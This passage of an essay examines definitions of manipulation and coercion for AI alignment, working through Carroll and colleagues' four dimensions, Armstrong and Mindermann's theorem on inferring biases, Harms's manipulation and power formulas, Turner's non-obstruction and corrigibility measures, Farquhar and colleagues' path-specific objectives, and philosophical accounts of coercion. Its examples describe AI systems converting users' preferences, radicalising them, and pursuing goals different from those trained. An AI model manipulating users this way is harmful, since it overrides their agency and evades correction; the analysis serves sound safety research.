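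Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could say the navigation app isn't manipulative because it exploits no vulnerability. Their answer would then depend on the idea of vulnerability, which is the less neutral half of their definition. A vulnerability in decision-making is a tendency to decide badly, so identifying one requires some idea of what deciding well involves. Lena's fondness for praise could be a weakness or part of what makes her a warm friend. Shared judgement would settle the clearest cases, such as a casino that targets people with gambling addictions.

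### Indifference to reasons

James used sound arguments because they would get him the money, and he would presumably have used bad ones if they had worked better. His plot suggests looking at how the influencer chooses his methods. Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In Klenk's version, a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel as he wishes.

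On this view the bridge briefing is manipulative, because the official picks facts for their effect on the minister. So is the flattery, if Ravi would have said the same to a miser with a car. The same lung photograph on the same packet could be manipulative or not, depending on why officials chose it. It is manipulative if they chose it only because it tested well and would have printed a misleading picture if that had tested better, but not if they chose it because it conveys how bad the disease is.

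This account also covers Armstrong's pleasant one-hour conversation, because the system in it is indifferent to whether its conclusion is right. An engineer could partly test for this indifference by changing the facts and checking whether the recommendation stays the same. If an assistant recommends the same savings account whatever the interest rates are, it is not responding to reasons that nearly all savers have.

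However, the engineer can't design that test without knowing that interest rates are a reason to choose an account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises accounts of this type for leaving open which reasons count, whether those the person would recognise herself, those she really has, or moral ones. If they are the reasons she would recognise, the definition depends on personal values. If they are the reasons she really has, it could require a full value model, though not for savings accounts, where shared judgement is enough.

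### The influencer's intention

Intention is the other promising value-free marker of manipulation, because it is a fact about the influencer. The strongest support for it comes from cases where the same effect seems manipulative only if someone intended it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case in which someone unintentionally triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive a former relationship. Nobody has manipulated Daniel, even though the influence bypasses his reasoning.

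Intending to influence someone is not enough to make an act manipulative, since every teacher does that. We could require an intention to lead the person astray, but then we need a standard for what counts as astray. This requirement may also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron likewise thinks that wanting someone to do something, and being reckless about how one gets them to do it, is enough for manipulation.

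Software raises the same problem. An algorithm that tries thousands of layouts and keeps whichever holds users' attention longest may end up with tricks we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But the algorithm doesn't intend anything in the way a person does. In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing our concept of manipulation to fit such machines. Another option is to blame designers who didn't take enough care. This keeps a mental state in the definition but requires a standard for how much care is enough.

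### Four dimensions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises these ideas into four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It avoids the human sense of intention, which makes its version easier to apply to software.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Engineers can look for this incentive in a diagram of causes and effects. It exists if a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through a user's beliefs or habits. For example, a recommender system may get more reward by making its users more predictable. Engineers can draw that path without knowing what is good for the users, though they do have to decide where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn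 to act on it.

A system has intent, in this sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues discuss a formal version, which requires that the system had an alternative and that its action was at least as good as any other according to its own world model and utility function. This definition is also value-free, since it refers only to the system's goals. However, intent defined this way is hard to measure, because engineers cannot easily read the world models and goals of systems such as language models.

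Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. This is also difficult to measure, because people misunderstand how systems work, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear whether people need to know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or only that it is there. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer would suit every context. A regulator could choose one, but covertness would then depend on the regulator's standard.

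Carroll and colleagues consider harm openly value-laden. Comparing a user with how she would otherwise have developed only moves the value judgement to the choice of comparison. But if the definition leaves harm out, it could count ordinary teaching as manipulation. They mention an AI system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe, it could plan how to do so, and the students may not know how it chooses the next exercise, so it could satisfy the other three conditions.

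To exclude the maths tutor without judging whether it does harm, we could ask whether the students agreed to it. Carroll and colleagues say that someone who knows about an influence and "meaningfully" assents to it has been persuaded, whereas someone who knows but does not assent has been coerced. The claim about coercion seems wrong, since a parent who sees through her son's nagging and reluctantly buys the phone has hardly been coerced. The claim about persuasion is more useful, although "meaningfully" needs explaining.

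They also suggest asking people directly, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. This would rely on personal values, but the platform would learn them from the answer to one question instead of guessing them from clicks. Carroll and colleagues warn that some of these wishes conflict with platforms' interests, and that respecting others may be unethical.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a bias

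Several of these definitions refer to a weakness or mistake in someone's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot discover such mistakes just by watching people. This rules out one way the definitions could be value-free.

They describe a person using three objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 according to how good it is by her own standards. Her planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

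The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Longer observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

One especially awkward alternative explanation reverses both the planner and the reward. For any planner *p*, define its opposite by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. A rational person who wants *R* therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the reverse and always chooses the worst way to get it.

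Suppose Nora orders coffee after dinner when the menu has no pictures, but orders chocolate cake when the waiter gives her a menu with a photograph of it. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the choices are worth to her | How she chooses | Worth of her order without the picture | Worth of her order with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Coffee 1, cake 0 without the picture; coffee 0, cake 1 with it | Takes the better option | 1 | 1 |
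| Anti-rational | The same numbers with minus signs | Takes the worse option | −1 | −1 |
| Misled by the picture | Coffee 1, cake 0 in both cases | Takes the better option, but orders whatever she sees in a picture | 1 | 0 |
| Helped by the picture | Coffee 0, cake 1 in both cases | Orders coffee out of habit unless a picture reminds her of something better | 0 | 1 |

The waiter exploits a bias only in the third explanation. In the first, the picture gives Nora an appetite for cake, and in the fourth it frees her from a dull habit. If she says the next morning that she regrets the cake, that is more behaviour to interpret. Her regret may show what she really wanted, or she may have enjoyed the cake and now feel guilty because of something she read about sugar. We would normally favour one of these readings, but only by assuming something about when people judge well.

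Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition of manipulation, or "overriding" someone's reward function, which applies once we have chosen an explanation. An AI system overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour earns much less, by that function, than it could have. If the third explanation is true, the picture lowers Nora's reward by 1, so showing it to her overrides her reward function, whereas if the fourth is true, not showing it does. They acknowledge the oddity that, because their definition has no natural default, not helping someone to be rational also counts as overriding. They add that the definition doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which an agency-protecting goal is supposed to protect.

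When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any program that explains Nora must contain enough information to produce her policy. Once a program has the policy, it needs only a little more code to describe a rational agent who gets a reward of 1 for whatever Nora does and 0 for everything else. Adding two minus signs turns this into the anti-rational agent. Both explanations are therefore nearly as simple as possible, and in the rational one Nora never makes a mistake.

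A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, but they don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is one character long.

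The theorem leaves open the possibility that people can know what Nora wants. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions" not learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions plus enough data would let an AI system infer the rest. Someone has to supply those assumptions, but they need not amount to a full value model. For example, a restaurant chain could decide to trust what customers say the next morning over what they order at the table. That would be a designer's standard, although applying it would still require asking the customers.

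The theorem also doesn't cover evidence about what happens inside a person. In an example from an appendix, Alice decides to stay in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same move. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, if they knew what its parts stood for.

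The same limits apply to inferring a manipulator's aims. An observer who sees only what Ravi says and does cannot infer what he wants without assuming something about how he reasons. Engineers can infer more about an AI system's aims, because they know how they trained it and can examine its workings. But training doesn't fully determine a system's goals. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems performed perfectly in training but pursued different goals in unfamiliar settings.

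## Defining manipulation by comparing what would otherwise have happened

Nora orders coffee whenever the menu has no pictures, so we can tell that the picture made a difference, even though her behaviour doesn't show whether she really prefers coffee or cake. Several alignment researchers have tried to define manipulation through comparisons like this, to avoid needing a theory of what is good for her. Some ask whether her values would be different if an AI system had done nothing, or whether the outcome would be different if she had wanted something else. Others calculate the system's reward as if it had never influenced her, so that it gains nothing by influencing her. Each approach needs a baseline, which is a situation to compare with what actually happens.

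### If the AI system had done nothing

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 to compare the values a person ends up with and the values she would have had if the AI system had done nothing. Let P(V | π) be the probabilities of the different values she might hold if the system follows policy π, and let P(V | π₀) be the same probabilities if it does nothing. A function called sim measures how similar the two distributions are, from 1 if they are identical down to 0 if they do not overlap. As long as the system takes no power away from her, its manipulation score is

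1 / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

The score is 0 if the system doesn't affect her values, and it rises the more the system shifts them. Harms suggests using e^(−D) for sim, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose Tom, a student, has a 90% chance of still caring more about fame than about friendship next year. After an AI system discusses the history of philosophy with him, the chance falls to 50%. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, which makes the similarity 0.6 and the manipulation score about 0.67. The score would be the same if the system had instead worn him down over several sleepless nights and left him with the same probabilities.

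Harms knew this and called the measure perhaps overly simple, because it discourages even a talk about the history of philosophy, but said he didn't know of a better one. He also thought a system trying to keep the similarity high might brainwash people into unlearning what they had learned from it.

A commenter raised the further problem that the system could not defend people against other manipulators. If an advertiser would have changed Tom's values had the system done nothing, shielding Tom moves him away from the baseline. Harms agreed and added that the system couldn't even give Tom tools to defend himself. At the extreme, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have influenced them without it.

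It is also hard to say what would happen if the system did nothing. Its owners would probably switch it off and build a replacement. If the replacement would have changed the owners' values, the original system has a reason to make the same changes.

Harms therefore suggested a shorter comparison, between the person's values now and what they would be if the system froze for a minute. A system using this baseline could build Tom a fortress against advertisers when he asked for one. But slow changes barely register in a short comparison. If the system moved Tom from 90% to 50% one percentage point at a time, the similarity would stay above 0.999 at every step, and the forty scores would add up to about 0.01 instead of 0.67.

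In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the do-nothing baseline is even worse than Harms admits, because plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant to protect only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and not their plans for getting them. In his view, the system may tell someone that a shop is closed, even though they will then cancel their trip, but it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them "intense stories about the suffering of pigs". He gave the example of driving home, finding that an accident had closed the road, and taking a detour while still judging outcomes the same way. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his criticism, but he still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the brain-like AI systems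 he studies.

Harms's reply deals with the example of the closed shop, but the example of the pigs is harder. If the listener already cared about every animal that can suffer but didn't realise how much pigs do, the stories corrected a factual mistake and changed only what she planned to eat. If she had cared only about people and pets, the stories changed her terminal values. She ate bacon beforehand in both cases, so we can't tell from her behaviour which is true. This is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

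Harms accepts that a system using his formula would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them, but he still hopes to avoid needing a theory of human values before anyone builds the system. This distinction is fair, because the system has to know what Tom values but doesn't have to judge whether fame is better than friendship. The definition therefore depends on personal values and on a designer's standard for how long the comparison should last.

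The do-nothing baseline also assumes that the values a person would have had without the system are the ones to protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100, but once it has converted him, he rates each further piece at 100. A system that maximizes the total of his ratings, counting each as he gives it, will convert him if it has more than two rounds. Most people would say the system should go by Bob's original values.

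However, the same numbers could also describe influence that seems welcome, such as violin lessons for a child who hates the first one and loves all the others. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify whose standard is right, so somebody has to make a normative choice. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing. Harms's measure has the second fault. Byrnes mentions another possible baseline, what the person would conclude after ideal reflection, but that requires knowing what she would value as well as what she values now.

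### If the person had wanted something else

Alex Turner, who defended measures of low impact against Armstrong, offers a test for manipulation that doesn't require knowing what the person wants. If he asks an AI system to help him choose shoes and would end up with blue ones no matter what he originally liked, the system is probably manipulating him. To apply the test, we imagine him with different preferences and check whether he would buy different shoes.

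Turner turned this idea into a condition called non-obstruction. The designers choose a set of goals that a person might have. The system is non-obstructive if, for every goal *P* in the set,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off),

where V_P is how well someone pursuing *P* can expect to do with the system switched on or off. In words, switching the system on doesn't make her worse off, whichever of these goals she has.

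He also proposed a measure of how far people can correct an AI system, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility. It is the largest possible mutual information between the person's current policy and the system's policy at some later time, where mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The measure is high if different human policies lead the system to adopt different policies, and zero if the system ends up with the same policy whatever the person does.

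Harms's version measures a person's power. Take two sets of values, *v* and *v′*, drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q. Her power is

E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v′*)].

In both terms her actual values are *v′*, while *v* determines the score. Having her act on values that she doesn't hold ensures that the system gets credit only for responding to her actions. Harms imagines a queen whose servants read her body language and bring her favourite food whatever she orders. She gets what she wants, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

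These measures are easier to compare in a small example. Ana is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. Without help, she makes herself whichever she wants. Consider three helpers:

- The *obliging helper* brings what Ana wants, which is what she orders.
- The *pushy helper* always gets her to order tea, though she goes on wanting whatever she wanted before.
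- The *converting helper* first makes her want tea, and then brings whatever she orders.

With the obliging helper, acting on *v* always gets Ana the drink that *v* favours, which is worth 1. Acting on *v′* gets her that drink only when *v* and *v′* agree, which is half the time. Her power is therefore 1 − ½ = ½. With the pushy helper, she gets tea whichever values she acts on, so her power is ½ − ½ = 0.

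The formula does not detect the converting helper. Q still gives coffee a probability of ½, because Harms fixes it in advance. The formula includes the case where Ana wants coffee after all, and in that case she would order it and get it. Her power is again ½, although in practice she will never want coffee again.

Harms was aware that a system which only increased people's power would have no aversion to brainwashing them. His full definition therefore combines power with the do-nothing comparison:

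manipulation = (1 + power lost) / sim − 1,

where the power lost is how far the person's power falls below what it would be if the system did nothing. The pushy helper costs Ana ½ and leaves her values alone, so it scores 1.5/1 − 1 = ½. The converting helper costs her no power but makes it almost certain that she wants tea. This gives a similarity of ½ and a score of 2 − 1 = 1.

| Measure | Obliging helper | Pushy helper | Converting helper |
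|---|---|---|---|
| Harms's power | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Non-obstruction, judged by what Ana wanted originally | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Non-obstruction, judged by what she wants afterwards | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Policy modification, counted from before the influence | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Policy modification, counted from after the influence | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Harms's manipulation score | 0 | ½ | 1 |

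For the policy-modification rows, the helper's policy is simply to bring tea or to bring coffee, and Ana's order determines which.

Every measure detects the pushy helper, but only those that use Ana's wishes from before the conversion detect the converting helper. After the conversion, she gets exactly what she asks for, so measures that use her later wishes miss the change.

But looking back has the same problem as the do-nothing baseline. Suppose Ana wants coffee, and an honest helper tells her that the milk has gone sour. She orders tea instead, which is worth 0 by her original wish, so the honest helper fails too. We could say that she originally wanted a pleasant drink and that the helper changed only her plan. Then we have to distinguish her values from her plans, as Harms did with the shop and the pigs.

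Turner's framework avoids this difficulty by assuming that the person has a fixed goal. He says non-obstruction may become incoherent without this assumption. He also thinks his framework explains why Armstrong found that the strongest kind of corrigibility requires knowledge of human values. To improve someone's prospects for many possible goals, a system has to know which kinds of persuasion help her and which exploit her.

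The test can also fail when the influence is honest. If someone has poisoned the coffee, any decent helper will say so, and nearly everyone will then choose tea, whatever they wanted before. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a test much like Turner's, under which advice is manipulative if the adviser can predict its outcome without knowing who is listening, but admitted that good advice sometimes leads different people to the same answer. To recognise the warning as good advice, we need at least the shared judgement that being poisoned is worse than going without coffee.

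Designers also have to choose the distribution of goals. They could use the actual probabilities of Ana's wishes instead of a fixed Q. If she wants tea with probability *p*, the obliging helper then gives her a power of 1 − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), or 2*p*(1 − *p*). The converting helper makes *p* almost 1, so the conversion shows up as a drop in her power to almost 0.

Unfortunately, this gives a helper an incentive to make Ana undecided. If she wants tea 90% of the time, her power is only 0.18, and making her undecided would raise it to 0.5. Harms noticed that a system using the actual probabilities would have a reason to make people's values more random, so he fixed Q in advance, giving simpler values more weight. In Ana's case, the fixed distribution removes the reason to unsettle her, but it also fails to rule out a helper who converts her.

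Turner's set of goals requires a similar choice. He points out that every AI system obstructs the goal of never having any AI system switched on, so the set has to leave that goal out. He also suggests that a system that didn't help with goals like torture would be harder to misuse. The chosen goals and their weights form a designer's standard, which probably draws on shared judgement about which goals are reasonable. The designer can choose them without learning anything about Ana.

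In a later essay, Harms described a worse flaw in his power formula. It appears with a fourth helper, which can tell what Ana really wants. This helper brings her salt water, which is worth −1 to her, if she orders what she wants, and otherwise brings what she ordered. In practice Ana orders what she wants, so she gets salt water every time.

Yet the formula gives her twice as much power with this helper as with the obliging one. When *v* and *v′* agree, the two terms cancel. When they differ, acting on *v* gets her a drink worth 1, while acting on *v′* gets her salt water, worth −1, because the order doesn't match her actual values. The difference is 2, and since *v* and *v′* differ half the time, her power is 1.

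Harms now recommends using the formula only as a cautionary tale. The obvious repair, dropping the subtraction and keeping the first term, gives the salt-water helper a score of 0 but doesn't distinguish the obliging helper from the converting helper, since both score 1.

### If the system gained nothing by influencing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the system's reason to seek influence rather than trying to measure that influence. Their method protects what they call delicate state, which is any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate action can easily harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They want to spare designers the "unenviable task" of writing down which preferences users ought to have.

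Using causal diagrams like those described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues cut every path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the delicate state. They do this by changing how they score an action *a*:

1. The designers choose a default action *ā*, such as what a trustworthy system would do.
2. They estimate how the delicate state, Z, would develop if the system took the default action.
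3. They calculate the reward for *a* as though Z had developed in that way.

Ordinary training rewards the system with U(*a*, Z_*a*), which includes *a*'s effect on the delicate state Z. The new objective is U(*a*, Z_*ā*), so the system gets no reward for changing Z.

Suppose Ana wants coffee. Her helper earns a reward of 6 for a coffee she enjoys, 10 for a tea she enjoys, and 0 for a drink she doesn't want. Tea earns more because it is cheaper to make. Under ordinary training, the helper does best by making her want tea and then serving it, which earns 10. If her wishes are the delicate state, the helper has to score that tea as though she still wanted coffee. The tea would then earn 0, so the helper brings coffee and earns 6.

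The helper can still respond to later changes. If Ana comes to prefer tea for reasons of her own, it can bring her tea the next day. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a system that is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary system pushes him into the river. A system with the new objective won't push him on purpose, so it takes the long path. But if he falls in, even because the system pushed him by accident, it takes the short path. Likewise, a helper that accidentally changed Ana's preference would be free to benefit from the change.

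The method also doesn't prevent influence that nobody intended. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated article recommendation service, where users become more interested in the topics they see. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed each user the same topics more often.

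Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be fairly stable, but see no easy way to prove it. Their reason is that most people can think for themselves, and others influence them in many directions. Still, the content that most interests someone might also radicalise her, so a service with no incentive to change her beliefs could radicalise her simply by showing her what interests her.

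Designers choose what to protect by their own standards. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty to the service, assuming that shaping people's tastes is improper but earning their loyalty with good recommendations is fine. A designer worried about compulsive use might protect loyalty too.

The designers also have to decide which default is trustworthy and which side effects would be bad. These decisions require at least shared judgement, but the designers can make them before anyone uses the system. The helper has to know that Ana wants coffee now, and it or its designers need some idea of how her tastes would develop on their own, but the helper never has to decide whether she ought to prefer tea.

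Byrnes considers a more general version of this approach, in which the AI gives people relevant information but doesn't try to make them want anything in particular. He thinks it fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering unfamiliar truths and explaining them to people. A good explainer notices where her listener is confused and looks for a clearer explanation. To do that, she has to care what he believes at the end. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, she can't simply aim at his beliefs and stay indifferent to his desires.

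The maths tutor from the previous section has this problem. If its designers protect everything students believe, it gains nothing by teaching them. The designers could protect only the students' interests and ambitions, but teaching can change those too. A student who comes to understand algebra may well decide to become an engineer.

A commenter suggested that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for a particular conclusion. If someone fully understood an argument and still rejected it because of a prejudice, the system would not try further to change their mind. The tutor could work hard to make a proof clear without caring whether anyone became a mathematician. The proposal also rules out Armstrong's pleasant one-hour conversation, because the system had chosen the conclusion in advance.

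This is a good answer to the claim that an explainer must be either indifferent or manipulative, but some cases remain difficult. Anyone who fully understands a valid proof and accepts its premises will normally accept the theorem, so the system cannot aim at understanding without also aiming at the conclusion. With less conclusive arguments, the system should keep explaining to a listener who disagrees if he has missed the point, but not if he is prejudiced. It needs a standard of good reasoning to tell the difference.

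The system also has to choose what to explain, much as the valet had to choose photographs. If Maya's assistant gives her a perfect understanding of teachers' salaries but tells her nothing about what teaching is like, it has pushed her towards accountancy, even if it aimed only to help her understand.

Another commenter proposed allowing the system to influence people's beliefs mainly on questions they have asked, without considering what they will do as a result. Maya would then decide what her assistant explains, and it wouldn't have to guess what matters to her. But she can't ask about a drawback she has never heard of. Suppose the assistant knows that most music teachers work in the evenings, when her children are at home. If it waits for her to ask, she may find out too late, and if it tells her without being asked, it is guessing that she will care.

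## Coercion and having a real choice

A goal that protects agency has to rule out coercion as well as manipulation. Defining coercion also seems to require a baseline, so that we can say whether a threat would make someone worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether we can choose that baseline without making moral judgements, and they have a similar disagreement about what it takes to have a real choice.

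### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out his conditions, which come roughly to this. One person coerces another out of doing something if

- he means to stop her from doing it,
- he credibly tells her that he will respond in a way that makes doing it less desirable to her than not doing it, and
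- she doesn't do it, partly in order to avoid that response.

These conditions refer to the victim's preferences, but they don't separate threats from offers. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but a drug company could put the same choice to a dying patient and might save her. To tell threats from offers, we compare the outcome the person likes less with what would normally happen. The robber's victim would normally keep her money and stay unhurt. Being shot for keeping it would leave her worse off than that, so he has threatened her. A travel agent's customer wouldn't normally get a free holiday, so she loses nothing by refusing to pay, and the agent has only made her an offer.

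However, "normally" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Nozick describes a slave-owner who beats his slave every day. One day the owner says he will skip the beating if the slave does some unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave expected a beating anyway, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all. Most of us would say the owner coerces him.

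Nozick uses whichever of the two baselines the victim prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so we use the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. We may suppose that, morally, the dealer should not supply the drug at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so we use that as the baseline, and the dealer's demand is a threat.

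Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. But if preferences always decided the baseline, we would find coercion almost everywhere. Customers would like free electricity, and against that baseline, a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them.

### Rights or preferences

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most prominent moralised account, which uses moral judgements to decide what counts as coercion. On his view, someone coerces a person if he threatens to make her worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. What is reasonable depends on the demand. A threatened beating may leave someone with no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but we might not say the same if the demand were to commit murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's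 *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer recognises several useful baselines for judging whether a threat would make someone worse off, and picks one according to what is at issue.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that moralised accounts misdescribe an old argument about capitalism. Socialists and defenders of the free market disagree about whether employers coerce workers who must accept bad wages or starve, and both sides think they are arguing about freedom. If coercion depended on rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and after that hardly anyone would care whether to call the wages coercive. Zimmerman also thinks coercion is bad because it frustrates the victim's desire not to face such a choice, or because it uses her preferences as a mere tool, rather than because it violates her rights.

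In his own account, he concedes that the slave-owner makes an offer but calls the offer coercive. An offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to start from some other situation, that situation is feasible, and the person making the offer actively keeps the recipient out of it. The slave would much rather be free, he could be, and his owner stops him. We can see all this without judging that slavery is wrong.

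On both accounts, the gunman coerces his victim. She has a right to her money and her life, and she would have kept both without him. Zimmerman's verdict would be the same even if the gunman robbed her regularly, because Zimmerman judges coercion by what she could have done without the demand, not by how the gunman usually behaves.

The police are a harder case for Wertheimer's test. An officer who tells a burglar to stop or face arrest doesn't threaten to make him worse off than he ought to be, so the officer's threat doesn't seem to count as coercion. Yet most people think the state coerces criminals and is often right to do so.

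To test whether harsh wage offers are coercive, Zimmerman imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job when his only alternative is to starve. The island's only other factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes him a similar offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland. On Wertheimer's account, the kidnapper's offer is also coercive, but whether the other owner's is depends on what he owes a stranded stranger. Zimmerman says only that actual wage offers are coercive if workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative and capitalists prevent them from having it.

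Suppose a doctor will treat a patient only if she pays. On Wertheimer's account, whether this is coercion depends on whether the patient has a right to free treatment. Two people who agree on all the other facts could disagree about whether the doctor coerces her because only one of them thinks health care is a right. On Zimmerman's account, it depends on whether the doctor keeps her from getting treatment on better terms. Zimmerman compares a seller who quietly corners the market in penicillin with one who has the only penicillin left after the rest is destroyed through no fault of his own. Both charge an outrageous price, but Zimmerman is inclined to say that only the seller who cornered the market coerces his customers. A doctor who happens to be the only one in town is like the seller with the surviving stock.

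Suppose instead that the doctor works in a public hospital, which pays him to treat everyone for free, and he demands a bribe, as he always does. This looks coercive, but it is unclear whether he prevents the patient from getting free treatment or merely fails to help her. If we say he prevents it because she is entitled to the treatment, we have brought rights back in. The same problem arises with a debtor who will repay an old loan only if the lender does an unpleasant job for him. Zimmerman says that the debtor prevents the lender from having the money, but if he didn't owe it, we would say that he had declined to give the lender any.

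An editor of the journal challenged Zimmerman with a similar pair of cases. In one, a thief takes a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it if the owner does a disagreeable task. In the other, the driver had stolen the car years earlier, and the rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. The only important difference is who has a right to the car. Zimmerman wasn't sure whether the rightful owner coerces the driver. He added that if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up a few intuitions.

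Even where his account avoids rights, it needs to know what the victim wants and how badly. Let *A* be the action that the coercer demands and *T* the consequence that he threatens. Zimmerman says that he coerces her only if

u(*A* and not *T*) − u(not *A* and *T*) ≥ *n*,

where u is the utility of each outcome for her and *n* is a positive threshold. Say that losing her money is worth −10 to her and dying is worth −10,000. The gunman's demand then scores −10 + 10,000 = 9,990. If he threatened only to tie her shoelaces together, which is worth −1, the demand would score −9, too low for any positive threshold. Zimmerman is unsure about "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", which scores about 1 in dollars. He doubts that anyone can place the threshold precisely.

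He also leaves open how to judge the case of a victim with a pathological fear of having her shoelaces tied together. Coercion depends on personal values if her own fear counts, but on something closer to shared judgement if only a rational person's fears count. The same question applies to Maya's unusual attachment to her desk by the window.

Scott Anderson's narrower account comes closer to being value-free. He ties coercion to an ability to enforce decisions through force, violence or the threat of them. We can usually recognise a gun or a locked cell without asking what anyone wants. But this account doesn't obviously cover an employer who says "take the transfer or we will dismiss you", and someone still has to judge which other pressures are enough like force to count as coercion.

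The broader accounts depend on some values, but not all of them. Wertheimer's account needs a list of rights, which designers could take from existing law. He develops it by surveying how American law treats contracts, blackmail and plea bargains. Such a list would be a designer's standard, while the test of a reasonable choice relies on shared judgement. Zimmerman replaces much of this with the victim's personal values, but his cases don't show that we can always recognise prevention without a view about rights. Neither account needs a full value model, because we can tell that the gunman coerces his victim without knowing what she ought to do with her life.

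### An adequate range of options

Someone can lack a real choice even if nobody threatens her. Joseph Raz gives two examples in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food to live without suffering but can hardly move. He can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, and she has time to think only about how to escape it. The man has only trivial choices to make, while the woman's choices matter only because a mistake would kill her. Raz thinks neither is autonomous.

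Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, summarise Raz's theory as requiring three things for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The man and the woman both lack adequate options. For Raz, an adequate range includes choices that shape a life as well as small, passing ones, and the options must differ. Hundreds of identical houses offer no real choice compared with a town flat and a suburban house.

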